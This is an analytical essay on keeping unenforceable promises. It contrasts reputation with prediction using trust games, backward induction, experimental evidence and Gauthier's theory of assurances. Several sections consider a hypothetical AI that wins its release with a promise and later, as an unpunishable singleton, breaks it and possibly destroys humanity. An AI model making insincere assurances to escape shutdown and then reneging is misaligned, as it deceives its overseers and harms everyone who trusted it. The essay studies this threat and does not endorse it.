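# Why keep a promise nobody can enforce: reputation versus being predicted

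## Two reasons to keep a promise after the other side has performed

In many agreements, one side acts first and relies on the other's promise to act later. For example, a bank lends money in March and the borrower repays it in September. The borrower usually has several reasons to repay. A court would enforce the debt, the bank would refuse the next loan, and the borrower would be ashamed to default. Philosophers and economists have long asked what happens when such reasons are absent and the second party, which already has what it wanted, can break its promise without penalty. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up the same question, because a machine might one day make a promise and then become too powerful for anyone to hold it to its word.

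The promisor makes the promise and performs second, while the promisee trusts him and performs first. One explanation of why the promisor might still perform is reputation. Other people will see a breach and treat him differently afterwards. Another explanation is prediction. The promisee trusted him because she forecast how he decides, and she would have turned him away had he been the kind of person who breaks such promises. Both explanations lead to the same conduct for most ordinary promises, but they diverge when nobody is left to see a breach.

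### A game with one promise

Suppose the promisee can pay 2 to trust the promisor. If she declines, both get 0. If she pays, the promisor gains 10 and then chooses whether to pay her the 4 he promised.

| What happens | Promisor gets | Promisee gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, promise kept | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Trust, promise broken | 10 | −2 |

The numbers stand for whatever each party cares about, which need not be money or comfort. A promisor who would spend the extra 4 on famine relief faces the same choice as one who would spend it on himself. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, a philosophical paper on how a person's aims give rise to reasons for acting, likewise describes an agent who wants life to go as well as possible but whose concerns may be for other people.

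Once the promisee has paid her 2 and the promisor has his 10, only his payment of 4 remains, and it is, in Gauthier's phrase, "a pure cost". He ends with 10 if he breaks his promise and 6 if he keeps it. The promisee can work this out too, so she expects to end with −2 if she trusts him and 0 if she refuses, and she refuses. Both end with 0, although a kept promise would have left him with 6 and her with 2. Gauthier reaches the same result with a farmer who wants help with his harvest and plans to move away once it is in.

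The promisor loses more than the promisee here, and he would gladly bind himself to keep his promise before she decides whether to perform. Saying that he will keep it does not help him, since a promisor who meant to break it would say the same. Nor can he complain that she is too suspicious, because she correctly predicts that he will break it.

Economists call this structure the trust game, which David Kreps introduced in 1990. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, describes it as a one-sided prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In the trust game, only the second mover faces this temptation. Arce, in *Taking corporate culture seriously*, notes that the game has only one equilibrium in which each player's plan is the best one at every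 point where that player might have to act, and that in this equilibrium the players miss the gains from mutual trust. He adds that this result clashes with intuition and with how people play the game in experiments. The arithmetic is therefore best read as showing that trust fails if the payoffs include everything the two parties care about and both parties know it.

If breaking the promise would make the promisor feel bad enough to outweigh the 4 he saves, the payoffs in the table are wrong for him and he does best by paying. This view, that people value keeping promises for its own sake, is a serious alternative to both the reputation and prediction explanations. However, it gives no reason to pay to a promisor who lacks that feeling.

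The promisee does not need to be certain that the promisor will pay. If she puts the chance that he will at *p*, trusting is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2, to her, which is positive when *p* is above one half. This is a special case of a rule that James takes from the sociologist Coleman: trust when the chance of good faith times the gain exceeds the chance of bad faith times the loss. James objects that the rule does not explain how the promisee arrives at *p*. How she arrives at it also matters to the promisor, because he has a reason to keep his word, beyond any feeling about promises, only if some estimate like *p* is tied to what he does. Reputation and prediction are two different ways the estimate can be tied to his conduct.

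### When no later dealings remain

Reputation changes the promisor's payoffs after the game. If other people will learn whether he paid, and he would lose later dealings worth more than 4 by breaking his promise, then breaking it leaves him worse off. A promisee who knows this can trust him even if he cares only about his own payoffs. James credits Kreps with this insight, with the proviso that the dealings must be likely enough to recur.

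The proviso leaves the last-period problem unsolved. When no later dealings remain, the threat of losing them gives no reason to keep a promise. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat exactly ten times. Neither player can retaliate after the tenth round, so betrayal is as advantageous in that round as in a game played once. An obvious fix is to leave the number of rounds uncertain, which is also more realistic, since people seldom know that they will never meet again.

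Sometimes, though, it is fairly clear that no future dealings depend on keeping the promise. The essay's example is the treaties that European powers made with Native American tribes and broke once the tribes could no longer resist. The essay acknowledges that this is mixed evidence about reputation, because the European states had no spotless record to protect, their leaders may have felt little obligation towards strangers, and in some cases a European faction mostly kept its side. The history shows that a party with nothing left to fear sometimes breaks its word, but it doesn't show how much of the treaty-breaking happened because no one was left whose trust the states needed.

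The treaties also differ from Gauthier's harvest in how the last period arrives. The farmer leaves, so his neighbours can no longer respond. The European powers stayed but grew strong enough that a response no longer mattered. This is more awkward for a promisee because her own performance may bring it about. If the 10 she makes possible is itself power over her, then by trusting the promisor she removes what would have made him keep his word.

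The extreme case is a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify, and a singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals. The case most relevant to promises is narrower. It is a single agent so powerful that no one can punish it or refuse it anything it needs, even if people see it break a promise and mind very much. Every promise it made while gaining power falls due in a last period, when others can no longer punish it for breaking its word, and this period may never end, since Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever.

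### Responding after the act and responding before it

An observer is someone who sees whether the promisor kept the promise and can act on that knowledge afterwards. A reputational reason to keep a promise rests on how observers will later respond. It therefore exists only if there is an observer who will respond in a way the promisor cares about.

A predictor decides whether to trust a promisor before the promise falls due, based on a forecast of whether he will keep it. She studies his character, record or way of thinking, and the reasoning she studies will later produce his act, so her forecast can track the act without any backward causation. If she predicts well, her trust depends on what he will do, in the sense that she would have refused a promisor whose reasoning ended in a breach. She need never learn whether he kept the promise.

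The same party usually fills both roles. A bank forecasts whether an applicant will repay, and two years later it records whether he did. Reputation also includes prediction, since people shun a known defaulter largely because they expect him to default again. The cases differ in whether the present act is evidence for the forecast that matters or the thing being forecast. A future lender can use this year's default as evidence, whereas this year's lender must decide whether to lend by forecasting whether the borrower will default.

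Two small changes to the game separate the reputational reason from the reason that comes from being predicted. If the outcome stays secret forever, the promisor has no reputational reason to pay, but a promisee who can read his character is in exactly the same position as before. If instead the promisee trusts anyone but publishes the result, the promisor may have an excellent reputational reason to pay her, but he has no reason that comes from her forecast, because she made none.

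To see what prediction could offer a promisor, we have to compare policies as well as single acts. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it might face, and it is judged as a whole. In the promise game the policies that matter are "if trusted, pay" and "if trusted, do not pay". Gauthier also assesses courses of action "taken as wholes", so that giving an honest assurance and later honouring it count as one choice. Against a perfect predictor, the policy of paying earns the promisor 6, and the policy of not paying earns him 0 because the promisee turns him away. No promisor she has read correctly can earn 10. Against a promisee who trusts everybody, the policy of paying still earns 6, but the policy of not paying earns 10. A policy-level reason to keep a promise is that having the policy of keeping it goes with having been trusted. This reason exists only where the promisee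 can tell keepers from breakers at least some of the time.

A critic will reply that when payment is due, the promisor is choosing only whether to pay 4, not which policy to follow. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects from now on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains it through the difference between an act that brings about a good state and an act that is merely a sign of one. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. Agents who take only the opaque box usually get $1,000,000. Causal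 decision theorists still recommend taking both, because the forecast has already been made and the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever it contains.

The promisor is in nearly the same position as an agent facing the opaque box, but he has less justification for paying because he knows that the promisee has trusted him and he already has the 10. Whether he pays now cannot affect her decision to trust him. Under causal decision theory, he should therefore refuse to pay unless an observer gives him a reputational reason to do so.

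Causal decision theorists can soften this. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reconciling position on which a rational person should prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box remains irrational when the moment comes. Applied to promises, this means a person should become a promise-keeper before the promisee assesses him, but would then be making a mistake each time he kept his word. Some philosophers accept this. Others take it as a sign that the theory is flawed, because the act it calls rational is one that a rational person would have arranged not to perform.

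### A promise from an AI that no one could punish

*If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical young AI that could grow into a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. The AI is indifferent to what humans want, but they can still shut it down. In return for being allowed to grow, it promises to devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future that humanity would consider wonderful. The humans perform first, by giving up the power to shut it down, and by the time the AI's turn comes, it is a singleton, so nobody can enforce the promise.

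The stakes are higher than in the small game, because the essay predicts that a superintelligence that broke such a promise would go on to kill humanity. Under Coleman's rule, when the possible loss is much larger than the gain, the promisee needs to be nearly certain that the promise will be kept, whereas odds slightly better than even were enough before. In most of the deals that AI researchers now discuss, the AI instead performs first (by handing over evidence of its own misbehaviour, for instance) and humans promise to pay. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a journalist's survey of these proposals, mentions paying an AI not to kill us and remarks that this "seems impossible to verify". *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* likewise assigns a lower value to a promise not to take over, since humans could probably confirm only afterwards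 that it had been kept.

If Anyone Builds It concludes that an AI that promised to pay humans for releasing it would not pay once it was a superintelligence. The essay doubts that the AI would have anything like human honour, and nobody could punish it by then. It argues that the AI would have a practical reason to keep its word if humans would not have released an AI that was going to renege. If they would have released any AI that asked, the superintelligence could see that its willingness to pay had not affected its release. The essay argues that humans are nowhere near able to predict whether an AI would renege. Someone could accept this claim about human abilities and still wonder whether a good forecast would give the AI any reason to pay.

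Prediction is attractive as a reason to keep a promise because humans make the forecast while they can still shut the AI down, and the power it gains later cannot change that forecast. But this timing also makes prediction doubtful as a reason. By the time the AI has to keep its promise, the forecast has already had its effect. Breaking the promise would not undo the AI's release, and nobody could punish it. It is therefore unclear whether prediction gives the AI a reason to keep its promise once the audience is gone, or whether it has the same problem as reputation.

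## The reputational account and where it stops

A merchant who cares only about profit may keep his word for forty years, because each payment protects his profits from later deals. To measure how strong this reason can be, suppose the promisor and promisee play the game from the last section repeatedly. In each round, the promisee can pay 2 to trust the promisor, who then gains 10 and owes her 4. If he ever breaks his promise, neither she nor anyone else will trust him again.

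When he decides whether to pay, he already has this round's 10. Paying costs him 4 now, but breaking his promise loses him the 6 he would have kept in every later round. Let *d* be the weight he puts on the next round compared with the present one, so that the round after next has weight *d*², and so on. The later rounds are then worth 6*d* + 6*d*² + 6*d*³ + … = 6*d*/(1 − *d*). He does at least as well by paying when this is at least 4, which means *d* is at least 0.4.

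The same steps work for any numbers. If trust brings the promisor a gain *G* and he has promised to hand back *c* of it, he does at least as well by keeping the promise when *d* is at least *c*/*G*. A promisor who owes a tenth of his gain needs a *d* of at least 0.1, and one who owes nine tenths needs at least 0.9.

The weight *d* is the promisor's patience multiplied by the chance of another deal. If he values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain today, and the chance of another deal is one half, *d* is 0.45 and he pays. If that chance falls to 0.4, *d* is 0.36 and he does not. Patience cannot make up for a low chance of another deal, since even a perfectly patient promisor has a *d* of 0.3 when that chance is 0.3.

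The threshold of 0.4 also depends on promisees noticing every breach and never forgiving one. If they refuse him for only one round after a breach, he loses 6*d*, and *d* must be at least two thirds. If they never forgive but notice only half of all breaches, *d* must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. A high *d* doesn't guarantee that anyone will trust him. If every promisee expects him to break his word, none of them trusts him, and he has no later gains to protect. Still, where breaches are public and dealings are likely to continue, reputation can make a selfish promisor reliable without any special theory of rationality, because he keeps his promises by choosing the act with the better consequences.

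### Working back from a known last round

Now suppose both parties know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, the promisor has no later gains to lose, so he would break his promise, and the promisee refuses to trust him. Because she will refuse in the tenth round whatever he does, he gains nothing by paying in the ninth, so she refuses then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to the eighth round and every earlier one. She never trusts him, although ten kept promises would have brought him 60 and her 20. The result would be the same with a thousand rounds.

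The best-known version of this argument concerns a threat instead of a promise. Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The store earns 5 in a town where no rival opens, 2 where it shares the market with one, and 0 where it fights a price war. It seems sensible to fight the first few rivals to deter the rest. If three price wars deterred the other 17, the store would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing every market.

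Yet once the twentieth rival has opened, a price war only costs the store money, so it will share that market. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that a reputation for ferocity is then worthless in the nineteenth market, because everyone knows the store will give way in the twentieth. The store therefore shares the nineteenth market as well, and so on back to the first. In the abstract of a 1974 version, Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning. He thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people actually behave.

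Backward induction requires the players to have common knowledge of which round is the last, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. The players must also be certain about each other's motives, and relaxing that assumption led to the most influential reply to Selten.

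### When the promisor might be a keeper

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) gave one player a small doubt about what kind of opponent he faced. To apply this idea to the promise game, suppose there are two rounds that count equally. There is a 0.3 chance that the promisor is a keeper, who always pays, and a 0.7 chance that he is an opportunist, who cares only about the payoffs. The promisee cannot tell which he is. She trusts him when she thinks the chance of payment is above one half, so she would refuse if there were only one round.

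With two rounds, the opportunist has a reason to imitate the keeper. He will break his promise in round two if she trusts him, but she will trust him only if he has not revealed himself in round one. If he always paid in round one, she would learn nothing from payment. She would still put the chance that he is a keeper at 0.3 and refuse him in round two, so he would gain nothing by paying. If he never paid in round one, she would take payment as proof that the promisor was a keeper and would trust him in round two. The opportunist would then want to pay 4 to gain 10. Neither plan is stable, so he must pay sometimes but not always.

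He has to pay with a probability that leaves her undecided in round two. If that probability is *k*, then after a payment the chance that he is a keeper is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*k*), which equals one half when *k* is 3/7. She has to trust him in round two with a probability that leaves him undecided in round one. Paying costs him 4 and gains him 10 if she then trusts him, so she trusts him with probability 0.4.

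The promisee now has good reason to trust him in round one. The chance that he pays is 0.6 (0.3 for the keeper plus 0.7 × 3/7 for the opportunist), so trusting is worth 0.4 to her. An opportunist expects to earn 10 over the two rounds, but would have earned nothing if she had known his motives. A keeper expects only 8.4, since he also pays in round two.

In longer games, trust can begin with an even smaller chance that the promisor is a keeper. That chance must be at least 1/4 with two rounds left, 1/8 with three, and 1/1,024 with ten. Each extra round halves the minimum, because the opportunist has more to gain from passing as a keeper. If the chance is 0.3 and the game has 100 rounds, the opportunist always pays in the first 98, pays with probability 3/7 in the 99th, and breaks his promise in the 100th if she trusts him. Uncertainty about his motives delays the last-period problem by 98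 rounds but does not remove it.

Kreps and colleagues proved their result for the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players are tempted to defect. There the unusual opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. They showed that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. For example, suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector earns 1.5 while his victim loses 1. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, their formula implies that a selfish player will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 rounds remain. They add that their limits are loose, so defection may well start much later.

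The same paper shows that in the prisoner's dilemma, doubt about whether one player enjoys mutual cooperation does not help if everyone knows that the other player is selfish. Such one-sided doubt is enough in the promise game, because only the promisor is tempted to break the promise.

Reputation can sustain cooperation even when nobody is deceived. Suppose the second player knows that the first is selfish, but the first is not sure that the second knows. The first then imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to be taken for a real tit-for-tat player, and the second plays along because cooperation benefits him as well. A promisor's good record may therefore reveal very little about his character, even to someone who benefits from it.

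### What people do as the end approaches

Experiments with a fixed number of rounds support much of this. In Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988), subjects played an eight-round lending game with the same structure as the promise game. A lender decided whether to make a loan, and a borrower who received one then chose whether to repay it. The experimenters gave a few borrowers payoffs that made repayment the better choice, and lenders knew the odds of meeting one.

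After many repetitions, borrowers who stood to gain from reneging mostly repaid early in the game and reneged late, roughly as the theory predicts. However, they repaid more often than predicted and kept repaying for longer. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders privately added 0.17 to the chance that a borrower preferred to repay. This assumption fits the data, but they inferred the number from the behaviour it was meant to explain. When later experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed, but not in the direction the model predicts. The evidence therefore supports the general pattern of early repayment and late default better than it supports the exact probabilities.

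Evidence on how experience changes the pattern long looked contradictory. Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that mutual defection set in earlier as subjects replayed a finite prisoner's dilemma with new partners, as one would expect if people gradually learn backward induction. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 reputation model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) and found that it predicted behaviour well. But their subjects began defecting later as they gained experience. In their ten-round games, the first defection came on average in round 1.5 the first time subjects played and in round 5.5 the last time.

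In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel largely resolved the conflict. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one with students at New York University. In the new experiment, each pair played a game of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either fairly safe or quite risky. Subjects then changed partners and started again, up to 30 times.

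In the eight-round game with the safer payoffs, cooperation in the opening round rose with experience while cooperation in the last round almost vanished:

| Share of subjects cooperating | Games 1–15 | Games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| Last round | 9.0% | 3.0% |

In the first few games, cooperation held up for about six rounds before falling sharply, and by the last few it held up for only four or five. Among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

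Subjects were learning in two ways at once. At first many switched between cooperation and defection. With practice they settled on a simple plan of cooperating until a chosen round, as long as the other player did, and then defecting. Learning this plan reduced early defections, which explains why Andreoni and Miller's subjects seemed to become more cooperative. Meanwhile, each subject had a reason to defect one round before their partner did, so the chosen round gradually moved earlier.

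The experiment also tested a common explanation for cooperation in long games, that people cannot reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues designed the risky eight-round game and the safer four-round game so that a player needed the same confidence in the partner for cooperation to be worthwhile in both. If difficulty reasoning backwards were the main cause, there should have been more first-round cooperation in the eight-round game. The two rates were not statistically different, and both mostly stayed between 40% and 60%. Subjects seem to have responded to the value and risk of continued cooperation, as one would expect from the reputational account.

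It is less clear how far the breakdown would eventually spread. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated a thousand games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the long, safer game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after much experience, though it was still slowly declining. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated evolving populations and found that cooperation could likewise flourish for long periods before exploitation wiped it out.

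Faster responses can shrink the problem further. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, let pairs change their moves at any instant during a 60-second prisoner's dilemma. In most versions the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%, although both players knew when the minute would end. The rate was less than half as high when the minute was divided into eight rounds, and close to zero in games played only once. If a player can respond to a betrayal within a second, the betrayer gains for only that second, so there is little point in defecting until the very end.

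The subjects in these experiments played for modest sums and made no promises before choosing their moves, so the results cannot show how people treat a solemn promise in a last round. But the experiments show that a known end often does no harm to a relationship until the final rounds. The danger in those rounds is greater when the promisor can gain more before anyone responds.

### A promisor who no longer needs trust

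A singleton's *d* is close to zero, even if it is extremely patient and goes on dealing with people for as long as they exist. A later round counts towards *d* only if the promisor would lose something if others didn't trust him, and a singleton can take whatever they would have given it. Suppose it is perfectly patient but thinks there is only a 1% chance, in each period, that it will need anyone's trust again. Then *d* is 0.01, and by keeping its promise it gives up 4 to protect later trust worth about 0.06.

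Under the condition on *d*, a promisor with a *d* of only 0.01 would still hand over up to a hundredth of what trust brings him. A singleton that was unsure of its supremacy, or that suspected simulators or distant aliens of watching, might therefore have some reputational reason to keep a promise that required little of it. But *If Anyone Builds It* describes a bargain in which the AI owes humanity a significant fraction of the universe's resources, and a slight doubt would not justify giving up that much.

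Uncertainty about motives helps even less. In the two-round example, the opportunist always breaks his promise in the last round, however good his record. A large final prize also makes the record less informative. Suppose the stakes in round two are a hundred times higher for both sides, so that trust brings the promisor 1,000. The opportunist would now give up 4 in round one for even a small chance of that prize. The equilibrium requires him to be indifferent between keeping and breaking his first promise, so the promisee must trust him in round two with a probability of only 0.004, even after he has kept it. Similarly, if an AI kept many small promises while humans could still shut it down, they would have little evidence that it would keep a much larger one, since an AI waiting for the largest prize would have kept the small ones too.

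Smaller steps, which helped in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, would help here only while humans can still stop. If humans gave up power a little at a time and the AI delivered part of what it had promised after each transfer, neither side would have much at stake in any one step. But at some point a transfer would leave humans unable to take back what they had given, and everything the AI still owed would then fall due in a last round. *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, mentions a similar gradual handover between two superintelligences. There, however, the power goes to a third machine that both trust to carry out the deal, and humans have no such machine.

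The supplement mainly argues that a victor is on its last round, and it gives the European powers that broke their treaties with Native Americans as an example. It also cites Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces in the eighteenth century. The British East India Company offered to help him become Bengal's ruler, but soon effectively ruled Bengal itself.

Neither case is a pure last round. A European power that broke one treaty while seeking others was closer to Selten's chain store, because future partners could learn from the breach. The Company also often began its operations in India with deals of this sort, so the trust of other local factions was useful to it. If these powers broke their word anyway, the cases show that a reputational reason can be too weak even when future partners can learn of the breach.

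The supplement also gives evidence on the other side. Many rulers generously rewarded those who had helped them to power, including foreigners. People also often cooperate in dilemmas they will rarely face again, which the supplement attributes to emotions shaped by evolution and to cultures that prize honour. But no human ruler has been a singleton. Each still needed soldiers, officials and allies who would notice how he treated his friends, so the rulers' generosity does not show that reputation would still matter to a singleton. A ruler who rewarded his helpers may have been protecting that support, or he may have cared about his word for its own sake, and we cannot tell which from the reward alone.

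## Gauthier's answer: reasoning in a way that earns trust

Gauthier adapted his story of the farmer who moves away after the harvest from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. The farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. Gauthier added details that remove the usual reasons for the farmer to return her help. The farmer is retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the community again, and he is indifferent to her welfare. Gauthier argues that the farmer still has good reason to help her once his own crops are harvested.

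### Why the farmer harvests alone

The neighbour will help the farmer only if she believes he will help her in return. Gauthier assumes that the farmer is a poor liar and that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so the farmer can convince her only with an assurance he means. Gauthier speaks of assurances instead of promises because he wants the reason for returning the help to come from the farmer's own aims, not from the moral force of promising.

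To give a sincere assurance, the farmer must intend to help and expect that he will. Suppose he always chooses the act with the best effects from that moment on. He can foresee that once his own crops are in, leaving for Florida will have the best effects. He thinks of himself as rational, so he expects to leave and cannot sincerely tell his neighbour that he will stay. She sees this and does not help him, so he harvests alone.

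So far this shows only which assurances the farmer can give. To show that he should honour one, Gauthier compares whole courses of action. The farmer would do best by sincerely assuring his neighbour and then leaving anyway. That could happen if he changed his mind, but he can't plan it, because an assurance he plans to break is not sincere. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it. Gauthier concludes that this is the farmer's reason to help, and that it must outweigh the burden of helping when the time comes. If it didn't, he would know this in advance and couldn't sincerely give the assurance.

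Gauthier thinks that if choosing correctly makes a person predictably worse off by his own standards, we should doubt the account of correct choice. One might object that harvesting alone is the best this farmer can do, because he would need to be kinder or a better liar to get help. Gauthier answers that being rational does not limit what a person can do in the way that lacking a talent does. A rational person can do whatever his abilities allow, and he uses his reasons to choose among those acts.

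The farmer's assurance would still be insincere if he weighed his reasons differently at different times. He would foresee that, although he gives most weight to the whole plan when he speaks to his neighbour, he will give most weight to the burden of keeping his word once his crops are in.

A more serious alternative is that the farmer should make himself irrational. He could convince himself, falsely, that he ought to return the help, and his sincere belief would win over his neighbour. Helping her would still be a mistake, even though he was wise to adopt the belief that led to it. Gauthier accepts that this position is consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when another account would not. On his account, we should judge a way of deliberating by all the consequences of having it, including both the opportunities it creates and the acts it selects. A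 farmer who reasons in a way that lets him honour his assurance gets help with his harvest, so both his way of reasoning and the act it leads to are rational.

### How well cooperators must recognise each other

Gauthier had defended an earlier version of this idea in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that is best for him. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, even when he could gain by betraying them, but does not extend this restraint to anyone else. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the book's argument that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because of the benefits it brings among similarly disposed people, and then rational to act on it.

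How much the disposition benefits someone depends on how well others can recognise it. Straightforward maximizers would never find a partner to exploit if everyone could read everyone else perfectly, but constrained maximizers couldn't avoid them without some way to tell who they were. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", which Koons (1994) explains to mean that each person has a reasonably good chance of identifying what type of decision-maker another is.

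We can calculate how good that chance must be. Suppose that betraying a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, non-cooperation 1/3, and being betrayed 0. Suppose also that half the population are constrained maximizers and that people meet at random. Let *p* now stand for the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for a cooperator and is betrayed.

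Everyone can expect at least the 1/3 from non-cooperation, adjusted for what happens in particular meetings:

- A constrained maximizer meets another half the time and then gains an extra 1/3 with probability *p*. The other half of the time he meets a straightforward maximizer and loses his 1/3 with probability *q*. He expects 1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6.
- A straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one half the time and then gains an extra 2/3 with probability *q*. He expects 1/3 + *q*/3.

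The constrained maximizer does better when *p*/6 − *q*/6 is greater than *q*/3, that is, when *p*/*q* exceeds 3. Two constrained maximizers who meet must be more than three times as likely to cooperate successfully as one is to be exploited when it meets a straightforward maximizer.

This condition is fairly demanding. Suppose each person judges others correctly four times in five, and that people's errors are independent. Two constrained maximizers cooperate only if both judge correctly, so *p* is 0.64, while *q* is 0.2. The ratio of *p* to *q* is 3.2, which is just enough. If people judge correctly only three times in four, the ratio falls to 2.25 and the straightforward maximizers do better.

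The condition also depends on how many people are constrained maximizers. With the same payoffs, if they make up a share *r* of the population, *p*/*q* must exceed 1 + 1/*r*. The ratio must be above 11 when only a tenth of people are constrained maximizers, and above 2 even when nearly everyone is. Constrained maximization is therefore much easier to sustain in a cooperative society than to start in an uncooperative one.

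Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument applies only to a single person entering a population that follows fixed rules. He argues that when two rational people each have to choose a disposition, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. If he is right, the calculation shows when a newcomer benefits from cooperating, but not why rational people would have become cooperative.

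A promise is simpler, because only the promisee has to judge the other party. In the promise game, let *p* be the chance that she trusts a keeper and *q* the chance that she trusts a breaker. A keeper expects 6*p* and a breaker expects 10*q*, so keepers do better only if she trusts breakers less than 60% as often as keepers. The more the promisor owes, the better she must be at telling the two apart. If he owes nine tenths of his gain, she must trust breakers less than a tenth as often as keepers.

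### When to carry on with a plan

Even a beneficial disposition may sometimes lead to a terrible act. In the 1980s Gauthier held that an act is rational if it carries out an intention that was rational to form. He applied this to nuclear deterrence, where a leader might be able to deter an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the enemy attacked anyway, retaliation would only add to the destruction. On Gauthier's early view it would still be rational, because forming the intention had been the leader's best chance of preventing the attack.

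In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier withdrew this conclusion and proposed a new test. When the time comes to keep a commitment, the agent should compare how his life will go if he honours it with how it would have gone if he had never made it. He should honour it if doing so leaves him at least as well off. Otherwise, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and he should do whatever is now best for him.

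The farmer passes this test, since sharing both harvests leaves him better off than harvesting alone. In the promise game, the promisor should pay the 4 he owes, because he ends with 6 and would have had 0 without the promise. If he had carelessly promised to pay 12, keeping it would leave him with −2, so he should break the promise.

Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with having made none, not with having made the best one available. He imagines a buyer who offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If the object is worth $100 to the buyer, he should pay in full, even though he now sees he offered too much. A seller who knew that buyers went back on any offer they came to regret would be foolish to deal with them.

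Gauthier's reason for keeping a promise therefore depends much less on how much the promisor must give up than a reputational reason does. By his test, the promisor should hand over whatever share of his gain he promised, as long as he still ends up better off than if he had never promised. A singleton could owe most of what it had gained and still have this reason to hand it over, if it could not have gained its power without a sincere assurance.

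Threats usually fail the test. Gauthier imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. The one who lives further along it decides to stop contributing, knowing that the other needs the lane anyway. The other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone. He would have been better off never making the threat. He therefore has no reason to carry it out, and since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make it.

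An assurance differs from a threat in what a person has gained by the time he has to act on it. The farmer who honours his assurance is returning help he has already received, while the farmer who ruins his own lane is carrying out a threat that has failed and gained him nothing.

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) doubts that this difference matters so much. Both farmers would be giving up something they could still have. The one who honours his assurance is still better off than if he had never given it, but MacIntosh doesn't see why this should decide what is rational. He also points out that a country that refuses to make threats may expose itself to an almost certain attack to avoid an unlikely disaster. If we should judge a way of reasoning by how well people who use it can expect to do, Gauthier's earlier view sometimes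 does better than his later one.

Risky assurances raise the same difficulty. In another of Gauthier's examples, the farmer's life will be worth 5 to him if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, it has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 and a 0.2 chance of being worth 0. Mutual help is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to assure her that he will return her help whatever happens. But if he is unlucky, honouring the assurance will leave him with 0 instead of 5, and by the new test he should not honour it. The only offer he can sincerely make is to return her help if he is lucky. That offer is worth 8 to her on average, and she can get 9 by working alone, so she refuses.

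Gauthier's solution is for people to commit themselves to general policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may cost more than it gains, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. In the same way, a farmer who regularly gives assurances can honour one that turns out badly, because his other assurances have served him well. However, no policy can justify an act that would leave a person worse off than if they had never had the policy. This rules out what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who carried it out.

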